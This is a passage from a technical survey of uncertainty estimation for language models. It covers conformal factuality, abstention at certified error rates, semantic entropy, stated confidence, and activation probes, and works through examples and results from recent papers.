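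Another solution, conformal factuality, removes doubtful claims from a single answer. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced it in 2024, and *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and a scorer rates how likely each claim is to be true. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the third is false. Its threshold is 0.70, because keeping only the claims above 0.70 removes the false one.

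As before, with 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the 90th smallest of these thresholds applies to all new answers. The probability that everything left in a new answer is true is then at least 90%.

If the final threshold were 0.92, the example answer would keep only one of its three true claims. At 0.96 it would keep none, and an empty answer counts as correct under this method. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim and how often those answers were fully correct. They found that strict targets often left answers empty or with too little content to be useful.

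A better scorer helps, and it doesn't have to be large. In the same tests, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as language models prompted to rate each claim. According to the abstract, the small model used more than 100 times less compute. The paper's per-call estimates show about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b, although in some tests the prompted models also rated each claim several times. The small model needs a reference text to compare the claims with.

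### Uneven coverage

A guarantee of 90% average coverage still allows coverage to differ widely between groups of questions. If four fifths of the questions are about common drugs and have 95% coverage, coverage on the remaining fifth, about rare drugs, can be as low as 70%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for abstention, where a threshold that keeps the average error under 10% can still allow a much higher error on hard questions. More calibration data would not fix this, because the threshold controls only the average error.

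The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each group, but this requires knowing the group of every new question and having enough labelled cases for each group. Rubashevskii and colleagues developed an adaptive version of conformal factuality that does not need groups. They use part of the labelled data to train a small network that predicts, from a numerical representation of a prompt, the threshold usually required for such a prompt. The method divides each score by the prediction for its prompt, then applies the usual ranking to the rest of the labelled data.

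If the network predicts badly, coverage becomes less even, but the overall guarantee still holds. The network is trained on data separate from the cases used for ranking, so dividing by its predictions rescales every score by the same rule and the scores stay exchangeable.

The experiment used 300 generated answers in each of eight categories, such as cities, films and artworks, with a coverage target of 80%. Coverage for Gemma-3 12B ranged from 65.1% on artworks to 87.7% on films with a single threshold, and from 77.7% to 81.4% with the adaptive version. The adaptive version reduced the average distance from the target from 6.45 to 0.85 points for Gemma and from 3.60 to 0.87 for Mistral 7B. Separate thresholds for known categories reduced it further, to 0.50 for Gemma and 0.33 for Mistral. The adaptive results also varied more across random splits of the data.

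However, the filter removed 80.7% of Gemma's correct claims and 82.0% of Mistral's, about as many as the single threshold did. The main problem was the quality of the claim scores. On Mistral, the best of them had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.360, compared with 0.189 for random scores. Adaptive thresholds spread the errors more evenly across topics but, like rescaling, can't make up for weak scores.

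### Abstaining at a chosen error rate

Many services must either give one answer or abstain. For them, the important figure is the error rate among the answers they give, which coverage does not control.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use a confidence bound to choose the threshold for abstaining. For each candidate threshold, they count the calibration answers that pass and the errors among them, then use these counts to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. They choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target error rate.

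The choice of bound greatly affects how many answers are needed to certify a target error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is exact for right-or-wrong outcomes. With 5 errors in 100 answers, it puts the error rate at no more than 10.2% with 95% confidence, which is just too high for a 10% target. At the same confidence, certifying a 5% target takes at least 59 answers with no errors, compared with 600 under the simpler Hoeffding bound. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, the Hoeffding version found no threshold in any of 100 random splits for six of the seven models, while the Clopper–Pearson version found one in every split for four.

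The table gives results with the Clopper–Pearson bound for five of the models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The confidence scores came from ten sampled answers per question.

| Model | Error with no abstention | 5% target: error | 5% target: answered | 10% target: error | 10% target: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
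| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 4.3% | 65.5% | 9.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 9.2% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

Vicuna-13B missed the 5% target. The method found a threshold for it in only 14 of 100 splits, and its figures come from those splits, which probably had unusually favourable calibration data. The guarantee allows occasional failures of this kind.

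But the published proof doesn't quite cover these experiments. It assumes a list of K thresholds fixed in advance and divides the permitted chance of failure by K, because each extra threshold is another opportunity to pass by luck. The experiments tried every observed score as a threshold without that correction. Dong and Shinnou justify this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, but such a test must stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues past it.

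Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that an earlier rule for setting the threshold can break its error guarantee because it favours thresholds that look good by chance. The rule keeps a running total. With a 10% target, each correct answer lowers the total by 0.1 and each wrong answer raises it by 0.9. The total goes up and down as the threshold loosens, and the rule picks the loosest threshold at which the total is low enough. The team constructed an exact case in which the true error rate exceeds the target.

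The repair starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then loosens it to admit a limited number of additional calibration cases. Suppose the starting threshold accepts half of all questions with a true error rate of 4%. Its safety margin against a 10% target is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.03. With 999 calibration cases, the less conservative of the paper's two conditions allows the threshold to move past at most 33 more cases, or about 3% of questions. The guarantee remains valid, but the gain is small, and the paper's experiments also showed little room to loosen the threshold when the margin was small.

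A team can instead fix how often the model answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, apply the conformal ranking to the uncertainty scores of past questions, which guarantees that the model answers a chosen share of new ones. This step needs no labels, and it suits a clinic whose staff can review, say, 20% of cases. The paper also derives a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers given, but this bound is not a firm guarantee because the derivation treats accuracy on the calibration set as the true accuracy. For a model that gets 60 of 100 calibration questions right, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

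Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared one such method, TruthRL, with a threshold on the same starting model, with both answering the same share of questions. The trained model made fewer errors, but only because it had become better at answering questions, not at choosing which ones to decline. A team can also adjust a threshold without retraining the model.

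### How much a model has to leave unanswered

Some targets require heavy abstention however good the confidence score is. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything. In the best case, every question it declines is one that it would have got wrong. If it answers a share s of the questions with an error rate of α, the errors add up to at most αs + (1 − s). This total has to be at least μ, so the share declined is at least

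(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, suggests checking this minimum abstention rate before running any calibration. A 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names from text had an error of 24%, so it would have to decline at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% target. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error of 42% would have to decline at least 35.6% to meet the same target.

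The same formula gives the minimum share of questions that each model in the table had to decline. At the 10% target, the minimum was 7.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, which declined 13.5%; 19.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, which declined 39.2%; and 27.4% for Vicuna-13B, which declined 86.8%. Part of each gap comes from the safety margin in the confidence bound, and the rest comes from scores that rank some wrong answers above right ones. Better scores can narrow the gap, but lowering the minimum requires a more accurate model.

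Kotte's tests covered six models and eight datasets, and few combinations could meet a strict target. The most successful of three bounds certified a threshold in 80 of 716 cases.

### Changes after calibration

All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. When Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after every case also failed in 14, at all seven step sizes tried. However, the formula in the paper lowers the required confidence after an error, which lets more answers through, so either the formula contains a misprint or the test was unfair to the method. A separate monitor, which needs the correct result for every case, certified none of the 16 transfers. A team can use it to detect that the guarantee has lapsed, but not to restore it.

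Claim filtering can also miss its target when the test claims differ from the calibration claims. When Chen and colleagues calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and tested it on claims from smaller open models, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data raised it again, but left many more answers empty.

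Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new input, as Lin and colleagues proposed in 2026. The weights have to reflect how the data have changed, which a team can only estimate. If few calibration cases resemble the new input, the effective calibration set is very small and the prediction sets grow.

Coverage can fall below its target even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. They ran eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with 4-bit weights, a temperature of 0.5 and a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% when they calibrated with the same settings, but calibrating with 11 other combinations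 of settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Coverage dropped less on the other three datasets.

The earlier question with logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0 shows how temperature does this. Suppose the second option is correct and the threshold is 0.85. At a temperature of 2, the option has a probability of 0.20, so its score of 0.80 is below the threshold and it stays in the prediction set. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is only 0.02, and the same threshold excludes it. The audit gives less information about quantisation, because its averages mix calibration settings that differ in both temperature and quantisation.

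If a team doesn't know which settings the service will use, it can calibrate separately for each and keep the largest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all of the tests but made the prediction sets larger. If the team knows the settings, it only needs to recalibrate for them. A team that refits its temperature on new data therefore also has to recompute its conformal threshold.

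## Sampling several answers and asking the model for its confidence

The thresholds in the previous section all need a confidence score, but many services return only text. To get a score from these services, a team can either ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, or ask it how sure it is.

### Semantic entropy and self-consistency

Agreement is easy to count when the answers are option letters. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" have to count as the same answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings:

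1. Sample K answers at a temperature above zero, so that they can differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. The usual test, as Gillis and Trappenberg describe it, is entailment in both directions: two answers share a group if each follows from the other, according to a separate model that judges entailment.
3. Divide each group's size by K to get its frequency p, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p log p over the groups.

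The test has to run in both directions. "Avoid grapefruit and alcohol" implies "avoid grapefruit", but not the reverse, and a pharmacist would treat them as different advice.

If ten samples split by meaning into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the three entropy terms, using natural logarithms, are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which sum to 0.80 nats. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten samples have the same meaning, to 2.30 nats, when all ten have different meanings.

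The overhead is ten generations plus the grouping. Checking every pair takes 45 comparisons, each with two entailment calls. A common shortcut compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, which takes between 11 and 23 comparisons here, depending on the order of the answers. The entailment model is usually small, so the generations dominate the cost. They can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but not the bill. (Probes that predict semantic entropy in one pass, a subject of the next section, avoid the sampling.)

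Self-consistency uses the same samples more simply. It returns the most common answer and takes that answer's share of the samples as the confidence, 0.7 in this example. The two scores can disagree. An even split between two meanings has an entropy of 0.69, so it counts as more certain under semantic entropy than the 7–2–1 split, even though each meaning has only half the samples. The share is already between 0 and 1, while entropy needs a fitted conversion to be read as a probability. With ten samples, however, the share is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the true probability is 0.7.

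Asking for a percentage is far cheaper than either. It adds a few words to the answer, or one short call afterwards.

### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies when the share of agreeing samples matches accuracy. It defines the probability of a meaning as the total probability of all the wordings that express it, and the model's semantic confidence as the probability of its most likely meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where this confidence is 70%, the most likely meaning is correct 70% of the time.

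Pretraining does not directly optimize semantic calibration, because its loss is computed on tokens rather than meanings. But a semantically miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. Suppose that on some set of questions the model has a semantic confidence of 70% but is right on only 60%. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the leading meaning by 6/7, and of every other wording by 4/3, lowers the confidence to 60%. The loss then rises by log(7/6), or 0.154 nats, on the 60% of questions where the leading meaning is right, and falls by log(4/3), or 0.288 nats, on the rest. The average loss falls by 0.023 nats per question.

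Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of the leading meaning according to the model's confidence would reduce the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such reduction that is easy to learn.

Whether it is easy for the model to make "Paris" answers less likely depends on the question. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to change the probabilities from the first word on. That requires estimating how likely the finished answer is to mean Paris before any word is written, though not whether Paris is correct. Such an estimate is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation, where the result only emerges at the end. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for step-by-step reasoning or for models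 tuned on rewards or preferences. Only the equivalence has a full proof, and the other steps rest on weaker theorems and on experiments.

The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The models came mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. (The paper's main text refers to Gemini, but its model list contains Google's open Gemma models.) The datasets were GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 for mathematics problems, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA for factual questions. The team drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning.

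Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were reliably calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Calibration did not improve with the base model's size or accuracy. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident, and in a family built on Mistral-7B, most of the loss of calibration again occurred during preference tuning.

Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics also caused miscalibration, but it made base models underconfident. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause.

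In a further test of the proposed mechanism, the team trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the spread of final answers the model would give. Where the adapter predicted this spread well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The worst cases were step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences. This check can be run without knowing the correct answers.

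The result is limited in practice because most services run post-trained models and few can draw 50 samples per question. Lowering the sampling temperature makes answers agree more often, so calibration at a temperature of 1 does not carry over to lower temperatures. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect failures on TruthfulQA, because its questions about popular misconceptions differ from typical training text.

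### Long answers from post-trained models

Answer consistency did better on post-trained models in a later benchmark. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, generated 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions with up to 20 models. They compared four confidence scores, including stated confidence and answer consistency, on long answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and found that only answer consistency was well calibrated.

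This seems to contradict the finding that tuning and step-by-step reasoning break calibration, but the two studies measure different things. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, which is an easier target than a free answer. One of their summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even if a model is 20 percentage points too confident in every bin. A cautious reading is that agreement remains informative after post-training, but a team should check the percentages before relying on them.

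The method also required a lot of computation. Four options with ten samples each make 40 generations per question. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, answers averaged 2,403 tokens, so one question took about 96,000 tokens.

### Asking for a percentage

Stated confidence did badly in that benchmark. The models mostly gave the same few high values, and the instruction-tuned models' values had no visible relation to accuracy. Some reasoning models did slightly better, notably OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on the hardest questions.

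Results for newer commercial models are more mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question answering by agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when irrelevant material buried it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 private questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. More reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models had lower Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

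A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometric analysis and stated its chance of resolving each one before trying. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. However, its estimates ranked the conjectures better than random ordering would, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70.

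That AUROC is based on nine successes and has a standard error of about 0.1. Some of the solutions also shared an argument. The model kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or above, so nothing is known about its lower estimates.

On a different task, the ranking disappeared. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify a young author's answer. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high number mainly reflected which model had produced it. This was one narrow task, but it shows that a team can't assume the ranking holds for its own questions.

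Part of the inflation comes from how the question about confidence is framed. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The same answer text appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

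| Way of asking, averaged over six models on MMLU | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points with Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points with Qwen3 30B. The remedy is to put the model's answer in the user's message when asking for confidence. This takes one short call and requires only text access.

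The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. The team asked about all four options of each question, so three quarters of the assessed answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence would help. Lowering confidence helps less when a model is right 80% of the time. The reframing also doesn't necessarily improve the ranking.

A model's answer can express uncertainty in phrases such as "very likely" or "I'm not sure" instead of numbers, and a table of the probabilities people assign to these phrases can convert them into numerical scores. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that this method outperformed semantic entropy for GPT-4o on SciQ science questions. Smaller models used a narrower range of phrases, and their wording tended to be overconfident.

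### The same wrong answer every time

Sampling several answers does not reveal an error that the model makes consistently. If the model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.95, all ten samples will agree on that answer about 60% of the time. The entropy is then 0 and the self-consistency score is 1, the same as when all ten samples agree on the correct answer.

A semantically calibrated model can still give wrong answers with high confidence. Of 1,000 questions it answers with 98% confidence, it gets about 20 wrong, and the samples don't show which ones.

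In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's default wrong answer. As models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

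Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary and so get higher uncertainty scores than the wrong ones.

Tied entropy scores severely limit abstention. Suppose that 60% of questions get ten identical samples and that 12% of those answers are wrong. These answers all have zero entropy, so a threshold must accept or reject them all, and even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers leaves an error rate of 12%.

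Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) observed such a floor in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. On biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% only if the model declined to answer nearly every question. When the team set thresholds to meet strict error targets, the actual error rate stayed well above those targets. On trivia questions, many of Qwen3 4B's answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy.

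The severity depended on the model. On the same trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B. Adding a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers lowered the floor, but this required labels and access to activations. All four models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

Taking more samples from the same model doesn't expose errors it makes consistently, but a different model might. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A team with only text access can put the question to a second model from another family and treat disagreement as a warning.

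### How the output-only methods compare

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, June 2026) compared 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. It used 500 questions from each of four datasets, three with open-ended answers and one, TruthfulQA, with multiple choice. Methods that needed repeated sampling used five samples per question.

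Two of the strongest methods build on stated confidence. In the first, the model lists several candidate answers with probabilities that sum to one, and for open questions it can assign some probability to "none of the above". Considering alternatives seems to reduce overconfidence. A team can prompt the model once, or prompt it several times and average the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing.

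The second, SteerConf, uses several prompts for the same question, ranging from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how stable that confidence is across prompts and by the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. For example, five prompts might yield confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with four of the five answers agreeing. The average is 0.76, the stability factor is 0.88 and the agreement is 0.8, so the final score is 0.54.

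The table lists some of the methods, ordered by how well they ranked open answers. Wang and Zhang rate the computation required only as low, medium or high, so the table's numbers of generations are derived from their settings.

| Method | Generations | AUROC, open answers | ECE, open answers | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 1 per prompt | 0.826 | 16% | 0.765 |
| Candidate probabilities, averaged | 5 | 0.825 | 9% | 0.844 |
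| Discussion among several agents | At least 10 | 0.787 | 16% | 0.734 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares one answer with the samples) | 6 | 0.783 | 15% | Not tested |
| Candidate probabilities, asked once | 1 | 0.771 | 14% | 0.795 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 | 16% | 0.692 |
| One stated percentage after reasoning | 1 | 0.721 | 23% | 0.758 |

The first two are effectively tied on ranking, but the averaged candidate probabilities are much better calibrated. SteerConf's confidence scores were far too low for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The model answered 96.4% of them correctly, but the ECE was 44%.

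Asking the model once for the probabilities of candidate answers matched or slightly beat semantic entropy on open answers, with a sixth of the generations. Using only five samples may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, since sampling methods improved with more samples in a separate test on Qwen3-4B. Methods that compared samples by entailment generally ranked answers better than those that compared them by embedding similarity, probably because two sentences that differ only in a date have almost the same embedding.

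The best multiple-choice score, 0.858, came from a method that has the model argue for each option before assigning probabilities. Semantic entropy did worse there than having the model state a single percentage. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests is likely to repeat it in every sample.

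## Small classifiers that read internal activations

Comparing sampled answers multiplies the computation needed for each answer and can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. A team that holds the model's weights can also use its activations as evidence. These are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether the coming answer will be right or whether a request is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe needs no extra generations.

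### From activations to a decision

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled cases and save the activations from one or more layers.
2. Train a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict the label from the activations.
3. Combine the scores of the individual tokens into one score for the whole text.
4. Score harmless cases that played no part in training, and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 1%. (For a probe that predicts wrong answers, correctly answered questions take the place of harmless cases.)

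For a linear probe on one layer, the score of token t is

sₜ = w · hₜ + b

Here hₜ is the token's activation, w is a learned list of weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a probability. An all-layer probe first joins the activations of every layer into one list.

Strict thresholds need many harmless cases. With 1,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% depends on the single highest score.

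Training is harder when the labels describe whole conversations but the probe has to score each token as it arrives. A harmful conversation may open the same way as many harmless ones. Ordinary training would push the scores on that opening towards 50%, because the label is sometimes "harmful" and sometimes not. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models, solves this by weighting the tokens in the loss. It averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weights each position in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. A position with an averaged score of 2 then gets about 400 times the weight of one with −4. The probe can score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation adds a lot to the loss.

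### What a probe costs

A linear probe on all L layers of a model, each of width d, needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2Ld operations per token. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a classifier reading the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs 377,000 operations per token, assuming the model has 46 layers of width 4,096. The model's configuration on Hugging Face lists 62 layers of width 5,376, so the correct figure is about 667,000. The classifier still adds little computation, since the model itself performs about 54 billion operations per token, roughly 80,000 times as many.

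Operation counts leave out the overhead of moving data and waiting for scores. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured that overhead for a probe on Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe needs about 690,000 operations per token, while Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. The test service held back every token until its score arrived.

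With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of the four graphics cards that served Beam reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth card cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per card was then about a fifth lower than without the probe.

Storing activations for training is also a problem, because those of all 62 Gemma layers take up about 667 gigabytes per million tokens at two bytes per number. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) recommend saving activations to disk when the probe uses only one layer, because this makes new designs quick to try. For probes on many layers, recomputing the activations during training can be more practical.

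In an earlier comparison on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. A detector made by retraining the model's final layer did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, but used more compute than a linear probe. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, which a later section explains, did better than probes on raw activations when inference compute is limited.

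### Predicting whether an answer is right

A linear probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model starts answering. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on activations recorded just after the model had processed a question, using three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. The probe's score also tended to be low when a model answered "I don't know". A service could use such a probe to send a question to a stronger model without first generating a bad answer.

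*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that the same probes performed worse on mathematical reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that models are well calibrated on short direct answers but not on worked solutions. One response is to apply the probe repeatedly while the model reasons, though the warning then comes later.

Correctness probes can be built from few labels, though they may not perform well. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) used 50 question-answer triples to find a direction in activation space that separates right answers from wrong ones. Scoring a candidate answer then takes one dot product. The AUROC was 0.693, well above that of the model's log-probabilities but too low for strict abstention. The contrast with wrong answers was essential because a direction based only on the change from question to answer mostly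 captured whether the text looked like an answer.

It isn't settled how much more the activations contain than the model's output. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* describes work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found facts that a model ranked highest internally but systematically failed to write. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* gives the answer "Mostly Not" in its full title. For a team choosing a method, the practical question is whether the probe ranks the team's own questions better than a score that doesn't require the activations.

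### Probes for semantic entropy

A semantic entropy probe predicts how widely the model's answers would vary in meaning, without sampling them. To train one, a team samples perhaps ten answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and labels the question "high" or "low". A logistic regression then learns to predict this label from the model's activations in a single forward pass. With 2,000 training questions, the team has to generate 20,000 answers, but only once.

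The main advantage of semantic entropy probes over correctness probes is that no one has to mark the answers as right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues introduced them in 2024 and found that they also generalized better to unfamiliar datasets. This may be because answers vary for similar reasons across subjects, while the features that go with wrong answers may be specific to one dataset.

But the probe has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because a question that always draws the same wrong answer is labeled "low entropy". A correctness probe is trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, so it learns that this answer is wrong. That may be why adding one helped Phillips and colleagues lower the error floor left by entropy alone.

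### Retuning the classification head

Many tuned models choose among fixed classes, for example to decide whether a comment is toxic. Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025), in *AdUE*, add an error detector to such a model after it has been through LoRA tuning. They copy its classification head, the last layer that turns the final activations into class probabilities p, and tune the copy to predict the model's errors. The original head still chooses the class, so accuracy stays the same. The new uncertainty score is

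U = 1 − (1/λ) log Σᵢ exp(λpᵢ)

The second term is a smooth version of the highest probability, which makes training easier. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and λ = 10, it equals 0.701. The loss rewards predicting errors and penalises moving far from the original confidence scores or the original weights.

These restrictions matter because a new head can easily have more parameters than there are training examples. Among six variants, the full method had the best average rank, 2.3. The copied head averaged 4.75 when its weights were randomly initialized, and a plain, randomly initialized linear layer came last at 5.35.

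AdUE's gains were small. Across two 7-billion-parameter models and five text datasets, it raised AUROC for detecting errors by 0 to 2.2 points over the model's highest class probability. For Llama-2-7B, AUROC rose from 86.3 to 88.4 on newsgroup posts and stayed at 77.8 on grammar judgements. On most datasets the gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. The team did not measure calibration and tested each model only on the dataset used to tune it, so AdUE's value on unfamiliar data is unknown.

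*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that predict a quantity instead of a class. It uses held-out data to fit a model of the prediction's variance to the intermediate layers, leaving the predictions unchanged. The method was competitive with networks that learn the prediction and its variance together.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on a frozen image model to predict which of two images would give the model the higher loss. Because they saved the activations first, training it for a large model took under two and a half hours on one graphics card, compared with 18 days for the standard method. A network that predicts errors does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs.

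The scores worked well on 11 of 12 image datasets not used in training. They ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.758 on Caltech101 and 0.740 on a set of pet photographs, compared with 0.791 on the training dataset. Blur, noise and covered areas all raised the predicted uncertainty. However, the scores were about as high on familiar datasets as on unfamiliar ones, and Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the network had learned only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from problems in the image itself, such as blur, rather than from an unfamiliar subject.

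Mahalanobis distance addresses the strange subject directly. It measures how far an input's activation z lies from the activations of the training data:

1. Compute the average activation μ꜀ of each class c in the training data.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations usually spread around their class averages.
3. For a new input, compute (z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀) for every class and keep the smallest value.

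The covariance matrix corrects for directions in which activations normally vary a lot. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A point 2 units from the average has a squared distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second. The method needs the training data's class labels but no examples of unfamiliar inputs, and it adds very little computation to a pass through the model.

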